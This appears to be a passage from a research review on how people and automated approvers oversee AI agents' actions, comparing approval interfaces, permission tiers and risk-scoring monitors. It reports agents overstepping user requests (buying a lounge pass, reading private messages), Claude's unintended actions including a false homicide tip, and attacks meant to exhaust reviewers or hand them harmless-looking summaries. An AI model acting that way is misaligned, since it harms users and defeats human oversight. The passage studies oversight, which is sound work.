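A better approval prompt would describe a command's effects as well as its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested this on automated approvers, using pairs of tasks with the same request and command. The command called a harmful tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Approvers that relied on the text blocked both. Giving approvers predicted effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while giving them observed effects reduced both. A harm estimate based only on the request and command would be the same for both tasks, however good the model.

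Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried something similar with people. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called "report.csv". The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces:

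| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The interface in the last row adds no new facts, only a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", with links to the evidence. After adjustment, adding this sentence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval ranges from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the danger depended on several steps in a chain, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two interfaces.

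The study had only 20 people per interface and was not preregistered, so it is better evidence that information helps than of how much it helps. All the statements of consequence were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause automation bias, and they want a study that tests this. Attackers may try to exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers out or to give them harmless-looking summaries.

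Explanations can also do harm. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged a language model's answers, with 25 people in each condition. Those who saw the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, accepted more of its answers as correct, including wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was lowest among people who saw points for and against. Answering questions differs from running commands, but the result is a reason for an approval prompt to include the case for refusing, especially if the agent requesting approval writes the explanation.

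### Sending fewer requests to people

Another approach is to ask people less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent worked, and none used "risk-adaptive screening".

Several products sort actions into tiers. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email it requires the user to watch, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person for a yes or no, or hand control to a person who can change the action's details before it runs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in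 usability, transparency and user control.

A preregistered experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't by themselves make people more watchful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. For another group, a model let eight actions through and asked the person about the other ten, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

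| | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| Model screens first | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| Person's own rules | 11 | 67% | 40% |

People whose prompts a model had screened were no better at refusing the seven actions than people who saw every prompt. The small difference could be chance, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. But the experiment does not support the hope that approvers who see fewer prompts will examine each one more carefully.

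The third group did worst, although its members had set the limits themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The approval rate was high partly because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt. Some of the actions were also barely harmful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which almost everyone approved. People in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that the approvals protect anything.

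*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts that let people limit the permissions they give an agent. When an agent asks to search files, for instance, an ordinary prompt offers "Allow Once" or "Always Allow" for the whole search tool, while the new prompt offers to allow searches in one folder. Sixteen people tried both kinds of prompt. They granted lasting permission with a limit on the new prompts 3.5 times as often as they chose "Always Allow" on the ordinary ones, and 15 preferred the new system. Such limits could reduce later prompts without giving the agent unrestricted access, but the study did not measure how much harm they prevented.

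### The missing harm estimate

None of these experiments gave approvers a calibrated harm estimate. Anthropic's testers and the game's players judged commands, and Hossain and colleagues' reviewers saw consequences without probabilities or amounts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) comes closer. Its system uses fixed rules and a language model to score the risk of agent actions from 0 to 100, and sends actions at or above a cut-off to a reviewer. But the reviewer is simulated and set to become less reliable after a certain number of reviews, so the paper assumes the effect of fatigue rather than measuring it in people. Three language model personas (cautious, pragmatic and strict) also agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were safe, needed approval or should be blocked.

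The best evidence on how an engineer would respond to "expected harm: low, 2 out of 10" therefore still comes from studies of surgeons, judges and social workers. A company that wanted to replace the 2 with a calibrated figure would also need to know which past actions did harm, which is hard even for a leading developer to observe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites. Claude also submitted a false homicide tip on July 18, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and Anthropic did not tell Philadelphia police about it until October 7, according to CBS News (2026).
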